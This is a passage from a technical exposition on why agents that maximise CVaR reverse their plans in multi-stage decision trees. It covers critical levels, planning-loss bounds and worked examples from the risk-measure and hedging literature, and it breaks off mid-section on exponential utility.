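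Shapiro traced the problem to this step in 2009. He observes that when the objective is a static CVaR, the threshold is an additional first-stage decision variable whose best value depends on every scenario in the tree. Later decisions that use this threshold therefore depend on scenarios that can no longer happen, which violates his principle of time consistency. In the main example, the agent keeps to its plan only if it uses a threshold chosen when a return of 2 was still possible. If it follows Shapiro's principle and chooses again from the remaining outcomes at the same α, it abandons the plan.

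### The same boundary in all three formulas

The threshold determines the outcome weights and the effective level. Outcomes below b have weight 1/α, outcomes above it have weight 0, and outcomes exactly at b have whatever weight brings the average to 1. The effective level is the fraction of the branch that this boundary puts in the tail. For the gamble, with the lowest optimal threshold in each case, the numbers are:

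| | Static objective | Re-evaluation in the bad branch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | −2 |
| Level inside the bad branch | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on −2, relative to its original probability | 10 | 100 |

All three rows show the same mistake about what α is a fraction of. At the start, α is a fraction of the whole distribution. In the bad branch, α would have to be 1 to keep the same outcomes in the tail, but the agent re-evaluates with updated probabilities and the original α.

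The threshold is the safest of the three to reason with, because the effective level and the weights can differ between plans. In the main example, all three give the same answer because both plans have an effective level of 1 in the bad branch. If the good branch returns 0.5 instead of 2, the tail under the plan to gamble contains the return −2 with probability 0.01 and the return 0.5 with probability 0.09, so the static CVaR is 0.25. Playing safe still gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble, but the re-evaluating agent still switches to the safe option in the bad branch.

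This time, the plan's tail takes only the return −2 from the bad branch, so the plan's effective level there is 0.1, the same as α. Carrying this level forward would not keep the agent on the plan, because the safe option still looks better at level 0.1. This comparison doesn't account for how playing safe would change the tail, which would then consist entirely of zeros from the bad branch and make the effective level there 1. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the average shortfall is 0.25 for the gamble and 0.5 for the safe option, so the agent gambles as planned. Godbout and Durand show that algorithms that carry a level forward while searching for the best plan can go wrong for related reasons.

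## How the reversal depends on the CVaR level

In the main example, an agent with α = 0.1 plans to gamble in the bad branch but plays safe once it gets there. With a much lower α, it would have planned to play safe, and with a much higher α, it would have gambled as planned.

If the agent gambles on every visit to the bad branch, the worst 30 of the thousand runs are the 10 losses and 20 of the 90 wins. The losses total −20 and the wins total 20, so these runs average 0, the same as the safe option's payoff. The gamble is better if the tail is larger than 30 runs, because it then includes more wins, and the safe option is better if the tail is smaller.

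The same 30 runs are 3% of the 1,000 runs the agent considers at the start and 30% of the 100 that remain in the bad branch. The agent therefore plans to gamble if α is above 0.03 but goes through with it only if α is above 0.3, so it reverses at every level in between.

### The critical level

The same reasoning works for any tree of this shape, and the formulas below follow from the definition of CVaR. Let p be the probability of the bad branch. In that branch, the safe option returns s, and the gamble returns l with probability q and h otherwise. The good branch returns G. As in the main example, l < s < h < G.

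Inside the bad branch, at a level β no larger than q, the gamble's tail contains only losses. Its CVaR is then l, which is worse than s. At a higher level, the tail contains all the losses and some wins:

CVaR_β(gamble) = [q·l + (β − q)·h] / β = h − q(h − l)/β

This value rises with β. Setting it equal to s gives the *critical level*:

c = q(h − l) / (h − s)

The gamble has the higher CVaR at levels above c, and the safe option does at levels below it. In the main example, c = 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.3. c is always above q, because some wins have to enter the tail before the gamble can match the safe option. It is below 1 only if the gamble is better than the safe option on average. Otherwise a CVaR agent has no reason to gamble at any level, at the start or later, so we assume c < 1 from here on.

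The re-evaluating agent uses level α in the branch, so it gambles when α > c. The plan depends on the effective level, which is α/p as long as α is below p, and 1 from there on. The plan is therefore to gamble when α > pc. The reversal occurs exactly when

pc < α < c

At either end of this range, the agent is indifferent at one of the two moments, so there is no strict reversal.

The range is never empty because p is less than 1, so every tree of this shape produces a reversal at some level if the gamble beats the safe option on average. The upper end doesn't depend on p, because an agent already in the bad branch no longer cares how likely it was to get there. The lower end is p times the upper end, so a rare bad branch gives a wide range.

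No level α strictly between 0 and 1 prevents reversals in every tree, either. A gamble with c above α and a bad branch with p below α/c will produce one. For example, an agent with α = 0.9 is close to indifferent to risk, but it reverses its plan if the safe return in the main example is raised from 0 to 0.68. The gamble still averages 0.7, so the agent plans to take it. In the bad branch, the gamble's CVaR at level 0.9 is 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67, so the agent takes the certain 0.68 instead.

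Realistic CVaR levels often fall inside the range that produces a reversal in the main example. Gagne and Dayan allowed α to vary between 0.1 and 1 when they fitted their model to people's choices, and the many participants with estimates below 0.2 would reverse in this tree. The level in the Basel rules, 0.025, is just below the range, so an agent with that level would play safe at both moments. But if the bad branch had a probability below 1/12 instead of 0.1, this agent would reverse too.

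### The planning loss at each level

The planning loss is the static CVaR of the plan to gamble minus the static CVaR of playing safe, because the agent ends up playing safe. Suppose first that p is below c, as in the main example.

When α is between pc and p, the whole tail lies in the bad branch. The plan to gamble has a static CVaR of h − q(h − l)p/α, and playing safe has a static CVaR of s. Since q(h − l) equals c(h − s), the difference simplifies to

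planning loss = (h − s)(1 − pc/α), for pc < α ≤ p

When α is between p and c, the tail contains all of the bad branch and part of the good one. The good branch contributes the same amount under both plans. The bad branch contributes p times the difference between the gamble's mean and s, divided by α. That difference in means is (h − s)(1 − c), so

planning loss = p(h − s)(1 − c)/α, for p ≤ α < c

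The two formulas agree at α = p. The cost of sticking, which the agent computes from inside the branch, is s − l when α is at most q. From there up to c, it is (h − s)(c/α − 1). For the main example, these formulas give:

| Level α | Plan | Choice in the bad branch | Planning loss | Cost of sticking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | safe option | safe option | 0 | no reversal |
| 0.05 | gamble | safe option | 0.40 | 2 |
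| 0.10 | gamble | safe option | 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.20 | gamble | safe option | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.29 | gamble | safe option | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | gamble | gamble | 0 | no reversal |

The planning loss is largest at α = 0.1, the probability of the bad branch. Raising α up to that level brings more of the gamble's wins into the tail, until the gamble is ahead by a total of 70 over the 100 runs in the bad branch. Raising α further adds no more wins. At α = 0.2 the gamble is still ahead by 70, but the agent now averages that lead over 200 runs, 100 of which end at 2 whatever it does in the bad branch.

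In this tree, the planning loss is largest when α = p, the level used in the main example. The loss then equals the gamble's average advantage over the safe option inside the branch, which is 0.7.

Just above α = 0.03, the loss is close to zero because the gamble improves the static objective only slightly. At α = 0.3, the loss drops suddenly. An agent with α = 0.299 loses 0.234, while an agent with α = 0.301 loses nothing, though their preferences at the start are nearly identical. Both are almost indifferent in the bad branch, but the first declines the gamble there and the second takes it. The gamble improves the static objective substantially at this level, so a tiny difference in preferences in that branch has a large effect on the plan's value.

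The cost of sticking follows the opposite pattern, falling from 2 at the lower end of the range toward 0 at the upper end. At α = 0.299, a fine of 0.004 for playing safe would be enough to keep the agent on its plan and prevent the loss of 0.234. At α = 0.031, the fine would have to exceed 2 to prevent a loss of only 0.03. A reversal that causes a larger loss under the original objective can therefore take a much smaller fine to prevent.

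Outside this range, the agent follows its plan. At α = 1 it maximizes the mean at both moments, so it chooses the gamble, which has the higher mean. For α near 0 it maximizes the worst case at both moments, so it declines the gamble, which has the lower worst case. Moving α away from either extreme doesn't immediately cause a reversal, because the effective level moves with α and the agent's choice changes only when c lies between the two levels.

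### How likely the bad branch is

Changing p in the main example, with everything else fixed, gives these results:

| Probability p of the bad branch | Range of reversal | Largest planning loss | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.7 | α = 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.7 | α = 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.3 | almost 0.5 | just below α = 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 to 0.3 | almost 0.1 | just below α = 0.3 |

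When the bad branch is rare, the reversal occurs over a wide range of α, but the loss is small over most of that range. With p = 0.01, the loss reaches 0.7 at α = 0.01 but falls to 0.07 at α = 0.1, because the bad branch makes up only a tenth of the tail at that level.

When p is above c, the loss has no peak inside the range. As α rises, the agent starts to gamble in the branch before the tail contains the whole branch, so only the first formula applies. With p = 0.5, the planning loss is 1 − 0.15/α. It is 0.25 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 at α = 0.25, and it rises toward 0.5 as α approaches 0.3, where the reversal disappears. In general, the loss can approach (h − s)(1 − p) but not reach it.

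As p approaches 1, the range and the loss both shrink to zero. An agent that is almost certain to enter the bad branch learns almost nothing by arriving there, and its effective level α/p is close to α.

For an agent with α fixed at 0.1, the planning loss is 7p until p reaches 0.1. It then falls as 1 − 3p and reaches zero at p = 1/3. This agent would therefore reverse whenever the bad branch has a probability below 1/3.

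### When the other branch is the worse one

So far the reversal has always gone from the gamble to the safe option, because the choice arises in the worse branch. If the other branch is the worse one, the reversal can go the other way, with the agent planning to take the safe option and then choosing the gamble.

Suppose the branch with the choice has probability 0.5 and offers the same two options as before, 0 for certain or the gamble between −2 and 1. The other branch returns −10. The agent's level is α = 0.6.

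In 1,000 runs, the worst 600 include all 500 runs that end at −10. Only 100 of the 500 runs with a choice can fit in the rest of the tail. If the agent gambles, these are the 50 losses and 50 of the 450 wins. They total −50, whereas 100 runs of the safe option total 0. The static CVaRs are

- gamble: (−5,000 − 50)/600 = −8.42
- safe option: −5,000/600 = −8.33

so the plan is to play safe. If the agent then reaches the branch with the choice, it considers the worst 60% of those 500 runs, which is 300 runs. If it gambles, they contain 50 losses and 250 wins, for an average of 0.5. The safe option is still worth 0, so the agent gambles.

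By its original standard, this agent now takes too much risk. The effective level in the branch was 100/500 = 0.2, below the critical level of 0.3, but the agent evaluates the gamble at level 0.6, which is above it. The planning loss is 0.08, and the loss from sticking to the plan is 0.5.

In general, if the other branch returns less than l, it fills the first 1 − p of the tail, so the effective level in the branch with the choice is (α − 1 + p)/p. This is lower than α whenever α is below 1. The reversal occurs when α is above c and between 1 − p and 1 − p(1 − c). With p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, that range is 0.5 to 0.65. The planning loss rises from 0 at α = 0.5 to a maximum of 0.18 at α = 0.55, then falls to 0 at α = 0.65. At levels up to 0.5, the tail consists entirely of returns of −10, so the agent has no preference between the plans and its later choice only breaks a tie.

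A reversal toward the gamble doesn't require a disaster in the other branch. If the return of the good branch in the original main example, with p = 0.1, is lowered from 2 to 0, an agent with α = 0.5 plans to play safe, because the plan to gamble has a static CVaR of 0.01 × (−2)/0.5 = −0.04. In the bad branch, the gamble has a conditional CVaR of 0.4, so the agent takes it. The same reversal occurs at every level between 0.3 and 0.93. At the start, the 900 runs that return 0 enter the tail before any of the gamble's wins, so the wins don't affect the static CVaR until α exceeds 0.91. The conditional CVaR in the bad branch excludes those 900 runs, so the wins affect it at lower levels.

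The returns in the branch the agent did not enter therefore determine whether it changes its mind and in which direction. Learning more can make a CVaR agent either more or less cautious.

### Bounds for other trees

These formulas cover trees with one choice between a gamble and a certain amount. For larger trees, *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, gives bounds on the distance between static CVaR and nested CVaR, which takes the CVaR of the returns in each branch and then the CVaR of those branch values. If the level is α at both stages, nested CVaR ranks the options inside a branch exactly as the re-evaluating agent does, so this distance is one way to describe how far re-evaluation departs from the original objective.

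Their bounds are ratios, which make sense only for nonnegative quantities. Let the cost of an outcome be the best return in the tree minus the outcome's own return. In the main example, the returns −2, 0, 1 and 2 then have costs 4, 2, 1 and 0. The CVaR of a cost is its average over the worst outcomes, so a lower CVaR is better.

If the static level is α and nested CVaR uses levels α₁ and α₂ at the first and second stages, the nested value of the cost is at most α/(α₁α₂) times the static value for any tree and any probabilities. If that ratio is below 1, the nested value is at most equal to the static value. When all three levels are α, the maximum factor is 1/α. With T stages, all at level α, it is 1/α^(T−1), so at α = 0.1 the maximum factor is 10 for two stages and 100 for three.

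The extra factor comes from reweighting the outcomes a second time, as the re-evaluating agent does in the bad branch.

In the main example, the plan to gamble has a static value of the cost of 1.3 and a nested value of 4. The ratio is about 3.1, well below the maximum of 10. If the gamble's wins paid 2 instead of 1, the only cost left would be the 4 that occurs with probability 0.01. The static value would then be 0.4, the nested value would still be 4, and the ratio would reach 10.

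Iancu and his coauthors also report a common opinion among practitioners, that applying a risk measure repeatedly must give a more pessimistic result than applying it once. They disprove it with a tree that has four equally likely branches, each with four equally likely outcomes. With suitable numbers, and restated in gains, every return is either −1 or 0 and the level is 3/4:

| Position | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
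|---|---|---|
| −1 for certain in two branches, and −1 half the time in the other two | −1 | −8/9 |
| −1 three times out of four in three branches, and 0 for certain in the fourth | −3/4 | −1 |

Nested CVaR is more favorable than static CVaR to the first position and less favorable to the second.

Iancu and colleagues show that nested CVaR with levels α₁ and α₂ at the two stages is never more pessimistic than static CVaR at level α exactly when α₁α₂ is at least α. Using α at both stages fails this condition when α is below 1, because α² is then smaller than α. Using √α at both stages meets it with equality. *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures* (Xin and Shapiro, 2012) gives a version of the condition for any number of stages, which *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) cites as sufficient.

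At α = 0.1, √α is about 0.316, slightly above the critical level of 0.3, so an agent that applied CVaR at level √α in the bad branch would gamble, as the original plan requires. This agreement depends on the numbers in this tree. If the gamble lost with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, the critical level would be 0.33, and the agent would play safe even though the static objective still favored the gamble.

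A guarantee in the opposite direction requires much more caution. To ensure that the nested value is never more favorable than the static one, the second-stage level in a branch with probability P can be at most (P − 1 + α)/P. If P is no larger than 1 − α, the agent has to use the worst case there. The bound is the branch's lowest possible effective level, which occurs when everything outside the branch enters the tail first. A guarantee for all returns has to cover that case. For P = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the bound is 0.2, which was the effective level in the example with the return of −10. In the bad branch of the main example, the agent would have to consider only the gamble's loss, even though the static objective counts all of the gamble's wins.

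In a regular tree, the cautious guarantee is less accurate than the one from using √α at both stages. The main example fits a tree with ten equally likely first outcomes, each followed by ten equally likely second outcomes. At α = 0.1 in such a tree, the best cautious version can overstate the static value of a cost by a factor of up to 10, while the version with √α at both stages understates it by a factor of at most 3.2.

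All of these results compare two evaluations of the same plan. The planning loss compares two plans under the same evaluation, so it needs a separate bound, but one follows in a few steps. Continue to measure costs from the best return in the tree, and suppose the re-evaluating agent has abandoned its plan in some branches:

1. The average cost of what the agent actually does is at most the average of its conditional CVaRs.
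2. These conditional CVaRs are no higher than the plan's in any branch, because the agent switches only when switching lowers them.
3. The average of the plan's conditional CVaRs is at most the plan's static CVaR. This is Pflug and Pichler's inequality, restated for costs.
4. The static CVaR of what the agent does is at most its average cost divided by α, because the costs in the tail cannot add up to more than all the costs together.

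The static CVaR of the agent's actual cost is therefore at most 1/α times that of its plan. If M is the best return in the tree and V is the static CVaR of the plan, both in gains, then

planning loss ≤ (1/α − 1)(M − V)

This bound holds for any two-stage tree, with any number of branches and choices. It is very loose for the main example, where it allows a loss of 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 and the actual loss is 0.7. But it cannot be improved in general, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the gamble's wins pay 2, the same as the good branch, and the safe option returns −1.6. At α = 0.1, the plan to gamble has a static CVaR of 1.6. In the bad branch, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent takes the certain −1.6 and gives up a 90% chance of winning 2. The planning loss is 3.2 and the bound is 3.6. As the safe return approaches −2 from above, the loss approaches the bound.

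The bound limits the planning loss when α is close to 1. At α = 0.9, the loss is at most a ninth of the distance between the plan's CVaR and the best possible return. In the earlier example with a safe return of 0.68, the loss is only about 0.002. At α = 0.1 the bound is 9 times that distance, and at the Basel level of 0.025 it is 39 times, so it barely limits the loss for agents that care mainly about rare disasters.

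## Other two-stage trees with a reversal

In the main example, only one branch offers a choice, the agent reaches it one time in ten, and no decision comes before the first outcome. Other published trees don't share these features. In some, the agent changes its mind whatever the first outcome is, or makes a decision before that outcome that makes sense only under the plan it later abandons.

### A reversal after every first outcome

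Pflug and Pichler compare two positions, Y and Y′, in a tree with two equally likely branches and two equally likely outcomes in each. Restated in gains, with α = 2/3, their example is:

| | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in the upper branch | −59 or −11 | −52 or −28 |
| Returns in the lower branch | −59 or −7 | −60 or 0 |
| Static CVaR | −47 | −49 |
| Conditional CVaR in the upper branch | −47 | −46 |
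| Conditional CVaR in the lower branch | −46 | −45 |

At the start, each outcome has probability 1/4, so the tail contains the two worst outcomes and two thirds of the next one. For Y, these outcomes are −59, −59 and −11, and their average is −47 when −11 gets two thirds the weight of each −59. Inside a branch, the tail contains the worse outcome and a third of the better one.

Y is ahead of Y′ by 2 at the start, but after the first outcome Y′ is ahead by 1 in every branch. The agent is therefore certain to change its mind, whereas in the main example it will probably never reach the branch where it does so.

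Pflug and Pichler treat each position as a package. If the agent can choose between Y and Y′ separately in each branch, it has four plans:

| Upper branch | Lower branch | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Y | −47 |
| Y | Y′ | −47.375 |
| Y′ | Y | −48.625 |
| Y′ | Y′ | −49 |

The best plan is to take Y in both branches. The re-evaluating agent takes Y′ in both, which is the worst of the four plans, and its planning loss is 2.

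The agent changes its mind in opposite directions in the two branches, even though its α stays the same. In the upper branch, it is more cautious than its plan and gives up the chance of −11 to avoid −59. In the lower branch, it is less cautious than its plan and accepts a slightly worse bad outcome, −60 instead of −59, for a better good one.

The effective levels explain both changes. When the agent plans to take Y throughout, the tail contains the −59 and two thirds of the −11 from the upper branch, which is 5/6 of that branch. From the lower branch it contains only the −59, which is 1/2. The re-evaluating agent uses 2/3 in both places. At the adjusted levels, Y is ahead everywhere, as it was at the start:

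| | Level | Y | Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper branch | 5/6 | −39.8 | −42.4 |
| Lower branch | 1/2 | −59 | −60 |

All four plans in this tree have the same effective levels, although these can differ between plans in other trees. The two worst outcomes always come from different branches, and the third worst always comes from the upper one. The reductions in CVaR from the two switches therefore add up exactly. The upper branch makes up 5/8 of the tail, so switching there lowers CVaR by 5/8 × 2.6 = 1.625. The lower branch makes up the other 3/8, so switching there lowers CVaR by 3/8 × 1 = 0.375.

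This double reversal, in which the agent plans to take Y in both branches but then takes Y′ in both, occurs only if the level α is between about 0.60 and 0.71.

### How rare a unanimous reversal is

Densing (2012) gives another tree of this kind in *Stochastic programming formulations of coherent multiperiod risk measurement*. It also has four equally likely outcomes, already stated as gains, and α is 1/2. Position X returns 34 or 31 in the upper branch and 0 or −2 in the lower one. Position Y returns 29 or 27 in the upper branch and 23 or −3 in the lower one. At the start, Y has the higher CVaR, 10 to −1. After the first outcome, X has the higher CVaR in both branches, 31 to 27 in the upper one and −2 to −3 in the lower one.

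If the agent can choose separately in each branch, however, only the lower branch has a true reversal. Under every plan, the worst half of the distribution is the lower branch, so the agent's choice in the upper branch doesn't affect the static CVaR, and switching to X there only breaks a tie. In the lower branch, the agent planned to accept an even chance of −3 in return for an even chance of 23. It later gives up the 23 to raise the worst outcome from −3 to −2, and its planning loss is 11. The mechanism is the same as in the main example, but the branch has probability 1/2 instead of 0.1.

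Densing also ran a simulation to see how often such trees arise by chance. The simulation drew the returns of two positions uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and counted the cases in which the ranking stayed the same over time. With two branches at each stage, the ranking stayed the same in 95% of cases at α = 0.5, 98% at α = 0.4 and 99% at α = 0.3. With eight branches at each stage, it stayed the same in nearly all cases.

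So it is unusual for every first outcome to overturn the original ranking, at least when returns are random. These figures don't measure how often a re-evaluating agent would abandon a plan, because a change of preference in one branch is enough for that, and the simulation counted only cases where the positions had a clear order. Real choices are also rarely between two unrelated sets of random numbers. Someone deciding between a safe option and a gamble faces a systematic trade-off between the tail and the average, and changes of level matter when there is such a trade-off.

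### A position that will certainly become acceptable

The six-outcome tree of Artzner and colleagues has a similar pattern, with a value of −1 at the start and 1 after either first outcome. In their tree, however, the position is fixed, and the question is whether a supervisor should accept it.

Artzner and colleagues interpret the value of a position as the largest amount its holder could withdraw while keeping it acceptable. A value of −1 means the holder must add 1 today. Tomorrow, whatever happens, the supervisor would let the holder withdraw that 1 and another 1. This may be a strange way to regulate a bank, but the holder has not abandoned a plan.

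The example is still important because the property that fails is so weak. It requires only that a position sure to be acceptable tomorrow is acceptable today. A criterion has this property if it takes the lowest mean over a set of probabilities and later conditions those same probabilities on what has happened, even if the set is not stable under pasting. This is because a probability that gives a mean of at least 0 in every branch also gives a mean of at least 0 overall. Conditional CVaR at a constant level lacks the property because it uses a new set of probabilities at each date.

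A supervisor who accepts positions with a CVaR of at least 0 can reject one that is certain to become acceptable, but can't accept one that is certain to become unacceptable. This is because static CVaR is never higher than the average of the conditional CVaRs, so if it is at least 0 today, the conditional CVaR must be at least 0 in some branch tomorrow.

A small change turns the example into a choice. Suppose that after the first outcome the agent can either keep the position, which returns −10, 12 or 14 in the upper branch and −20, 22 or 22 in the lower one, or exchange it for a certain 0. The static CVaR is the average of the worst four of the six outcomes:

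| Plan | Worst four outcomes | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange in both branches | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Keep in both branches | −20, −10, 12, 14 | −1 |
| Keep only in the upper branch | −10, 0, 0, 0 | −2.5 |
| Keep only in the lower branch | −20, 0, 0, 0 | −5 |

The best plan is to exchange the position in both branches. The re-evaluating agent keeps it in both, because the position is then worth 1. The planning loss is 1. This time, both changes of mind are toward more risk.

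Unlike in Pflug and Pichler's tree, the reductions in static CVaR from the two switches do not add up here. Each switch alone lowers it more than both do together. When the agent keeps the position in both branches, the returns of 12 and 14 enter the tail and offset part of the losses. When it keeps the position in only one branch, zeros from the other take their place. Correcting one reversal can therefore make the overall result worse if another remains. Persuading this agent to follow its plan in the lower branch only, for example, would lower its static CVaR from −1 to −2.5.

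### An investor who also cares about the average

Rudloff and colleagues study an investor whose objective puts weight λ on CVaR and weight 1 − λ on average final wealth. The investor starts with 1 and can divide it between a safe asset with zero return and a risky asset that either doubles or loses half its value, with equal probability. After the first period, the investor can divide the money again. Borrowing is not allowed. The confidence level is 95%, so α = 0.05.

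There are four paths over two periods, each with probability 0.25, so CVaR at this level is the worst final wealth. With λ = 0.5, the best plan is to start with half the money in the risky asset. If a loss reduces wealth to 0.75, the plan is to move everything to the safe asset. If a gain raises wealth to 1.5, the plan is to move everything to the risky asset, since even a loss would then leave 0.75, no worse than the worst case elsewhere.

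The investor follows the second part of this plan but not the first. After a gain, putting 1.5 in the risky asset leads to 3 or 0.75, so the average is 1.875 and the worst case is 0.75. The objective inside the branch is 1.3125, compared with 1.5 for the safe asset, so the investor moves everything to the safe asset.

| | Plan | What the investor does |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after two gains | 3 | 1.5 |
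| Wealth after a gain, then a loss | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Wealth after a first-period loss | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average wealth | 1.3125 | 1.125 |
| CVaR | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Objective | 1.03125 | 0.9375 |

The reversal lowers the objective by (1.03125 − 0.9375) / 1.03125 = 9.09% of its planned value. The entire loss comes from the average, because the CVaR is 0.75 either way. The investor reverses because the objective combines the average and CVaR. An investor who cared about only one of them would not have reversed.

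The reversal also makes the first decision a bad one. An investor who never bought the risky asset would finish with 1 for certain, for an objective of 1. This is below the planned 1.03125 but above the 0.9375 the investor actually gets. Buying the risky asset at the start was worthwhile only because it prepared for a larger bet after a gain, and the investor then declines that bet.

A lower weight on CVaR moves the reversal to the other branch. With λ = 0.3, the best plan is to put everything in the risky asset, leave it there after a gain, and move to safety after a loss. After a loss, however, the investor prefers to stay in the risky asset, and so now takes more risk than planned. This lowers the objective from 1.2 to 1.169, a gap of 2.60%.

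The direction changes at λ = 1/3. With one period left, each unit in the risky asset adds 0.25 to average wealth and takes 0.5 off the worst case. An investor with λ below 1/3 finds this worthwhile and one with λ above 1/3 does not. Working through the two-period problem for every weight gives these results:

- Up to λ = 0.2, the investor stays in the risky asset throughout, as planned.
- Between 0.2 and 1/3, the investor plans to leave the risky asset after a loss but stays in it.
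- Between 1/3 and 5/9, the investor plans to bet everything after a gain but moves to safety.
- Above 5/9, the investor never buys the risky asset, so there is no plan to abandon.

### Longer horizons

Rudloff and colleagues also calculated the gap for horizons of up to ten periods. Some of their results are:

| Weight λ on CVaR | 2 periods | 3 periods | 5 periods | 7 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
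| 0.3 | 2.60% | 2.18% | 0.63% | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| 0.4 | 13.64% | 19.42% | 21.20% | 20.24% | 20.06% |
| 0.5 | 9.09% | 22.97% | 29.24% | 28.40% | 28.12% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 5.62% | 40.78% | 51.66% | 51.80% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.85% | 63.09% |

For weights of 0.4 and above, the gap generally grows with the horizon and then levels off, and more cautious investors eventually have larger gaps. The highest reported gap is 67.58%, for λ = 0.8 and ten periods. At λ = 0.3, the gap shrinks as the horizon grows. An investor with this weight takes a lot of risk both in the plan and in practice, and as average wealth grows, a badly timed risk after a loss probably matters less and less to the objective.

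The zeros in the table follow from a short calculation. Suppose the investor is willing to let the worst case fall by a small amount c. The risky asset can lose half its value, so the investor can put 2c into it. After a gain, the amount that can safely be lost has grown to 3c. After a loss, it is 0, and the investor stays in the safe asset from then on. On average this amount grows by a factor of 1.5 each period, so over T periods the plan adds (1.5^T − 1)c to average wealth and takes c off the worst case. That is worthwhile if

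(1 − λ)(1.5^T − 1) > λ, or equivalently λ < 1 − (2/3)^T

The limit is 0.56 for two periods, 0.70 for three, 0.87 for five and 0.91 for six. An investor with λ = 0.9 therefore buys the risky asset only if the horizon is at least six periods. This matches Rudloff and colleagues' results, in which the first nonzero gap at that weight is 0.41%, at six periods.

The same limit shows why a longer horizon gives the investor more to abandon. Each period that passes shortens the remaining horizon and lowers the limit. With λ = 0.7 and three periods to go, the investor is just willing to start. After one period, the limit has dropped to 0.56, and the investor sells everything. A long horizon makes the first purchase look attractive because of a series of growing bets, most of which the investor will later refuse. (The percentages at different horizons are shares of different planned values, so they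 can't be read as amounts of money.)

### Setting aside too little for an option

In these trees, the reversal harms only the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (Marzban, Delage and Li, 2021) gives an example that assigns a price to the plan, so someone who relies on the price can end up short of money.

A trader sells a call option, which entitles the buyer to the amount by which a stock's final price exceeds 100. To offset what may be owed, the trader borrows at zero interest and holds some of the stock. The price starts at 100 and moves twice, each time to one of three equally likely values. The trader uses CVaR at a confidence level of 60%, so α = 0.4, and the best plan begins with 0.934 shares. After the first move, the planned holding and the one the trader actually prefers are:

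| Price after the first move | Possible final prices | Planned shares | Shares after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 270, 150 or 75 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 100 | 180, 100 or 50 | 0.767 | 0.615 |
| 80 | 120, 80 or 64 | 0.500 | 0.357 |

Under the plan, the static CVaR is −26.36, so a trader who charged 26.36 for the option would think the price covered the risk. With the holdings the trader will actually choose, the static CVaR is −27.94, so the price is too low by 1.58, or 6%.

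In the middle row, holding 0.767 shares gives a final return of −18.7 if the stock goes to 180, 0 if it stays at 100, and −38.3 if it falls to 50. To reduce the largest loss, the trader can hold 0.615 shares instead, which makes both negative returns −30.8. Inside the branch, the tail holds the worst outcome and a fifth of the next one, so this change raises the conditional CVaR from −35.1 to −30.8. At the start, the tail includes more of the branch, so the static objective gives the −18.7 enough weight that worsening it by 12 outweighs improving the −38.3 by less than 8.

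The conditions for the best hedge imply that the plan's effective levels are about 0.19 after a rise to 150, 0.54 if the price stays at 100, and 0.47 after a fall to 80. They average 0.4, as they must when the branches are equally likely. The trader re-evaluates at 0.4 everywhere. This is more cautious than the plan when the price stays the same or falls, and the trader buys less stock in both cases. After a rise, 0.4 is less cautious than the plan, but the trader's holding doesn't change because the same hedge is best at every level up to 0.54. A change of level therefore causes a reversal only if it moves the agent past a point where its best choice changes, like the critical level in the main example.

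A similar conflict appears in a much larger problem, where nobody could draw the tree. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained neural networks to hedge an option on a basket of stocks by trading every day for a year. One network maximized static CVaR, and six others used versions of nested CVaR. The option was worth about $12. With α = 0.05 for both training and testing, the results in gains were:

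| Time to maturity in the test | Static CVaR network | Nested CVaR networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −4.16 | −5.37 to −4.84 |
| 6 months | −4.35 | −3.98 to −3.64 |
| 2 months | −4.63 | −3.68 to −3.58 |

The network trained on static CVaR is best over the full year, the horizon it was trained for. With six months or less to go, all the others do better by the same measure. A trader who re-evaluated then would want to replace the hedge chosen at the start.

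This evidence is less direct than that from the small trees. Zhang and Godin began each shorter test from fresh starting conditions, not from the situations a hedge would have reached after six months of trading. Training is also imperfect. At α = 0.01, the static network performed worse than several of the others even over the full year, and Zhang and Godin suggest this may be partly because there are too few examples in such a small tail.

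### Where the reversal falls

The small trees differ in which branch the agent changes its mind and in which direction:

| Tree | α | Where the agent leaves its plan | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example (Gagne and Dayan) | 0.1 | after the bad outcome | less risk |
| Pflug and Pichler | 2/3 | after either outcome | less risk in the upper branch, more in the lower |
| Artzner and colleagues, with the option to exchange | 2/3 | after either outcome | more risk |
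| Rudloff and colleagues, λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | after a gain | less risk |
| Rudloff and colleagues, λ = 0.3 | 0.05 | after a loss | more risk |
| Marzban and colleagues | 0.4 | if the price stays the same or falls | less risk |

Good or bad news alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent becomes more cautious. The agent in the main example and the investor with λ = 0.5 both plan a bet and later refuse it, one after bad news and the other after good news.

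Both had planned to go by the average in that branch, but for opposite reasons. In the main example, the whole branch lies in the tail, so CVaR depends on the branch's average. For the investor, the bet after a gain doesn't lower the worst case, so it affects only the other half of the objective, the average. If the investor's objective were CVaR alone, the investor would be indifferent to the bet when planning, and refusing it later would only break a tie.

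## Criteria that do not reverse

In the main example, agents at both ends of the CVaR scale keep to their plans. The one that maximizes the mean gambles, and the one that maximizes the worst case plays safe. An agent whose attitude to risk lies between these two can also avoid ever reversing, but it must use a criterion other than CVaR.

### Exponential utility and fixed targets

Suppose the agent gives each return x a penalty of e^(−γx) and chooses the plan with the lowest average penalty. Economists call this exponential utility. The positive number γ sets the aversion to risk, since a larger γ makes the penalty grow faster as the return falls. In the main example, the average penalties are:

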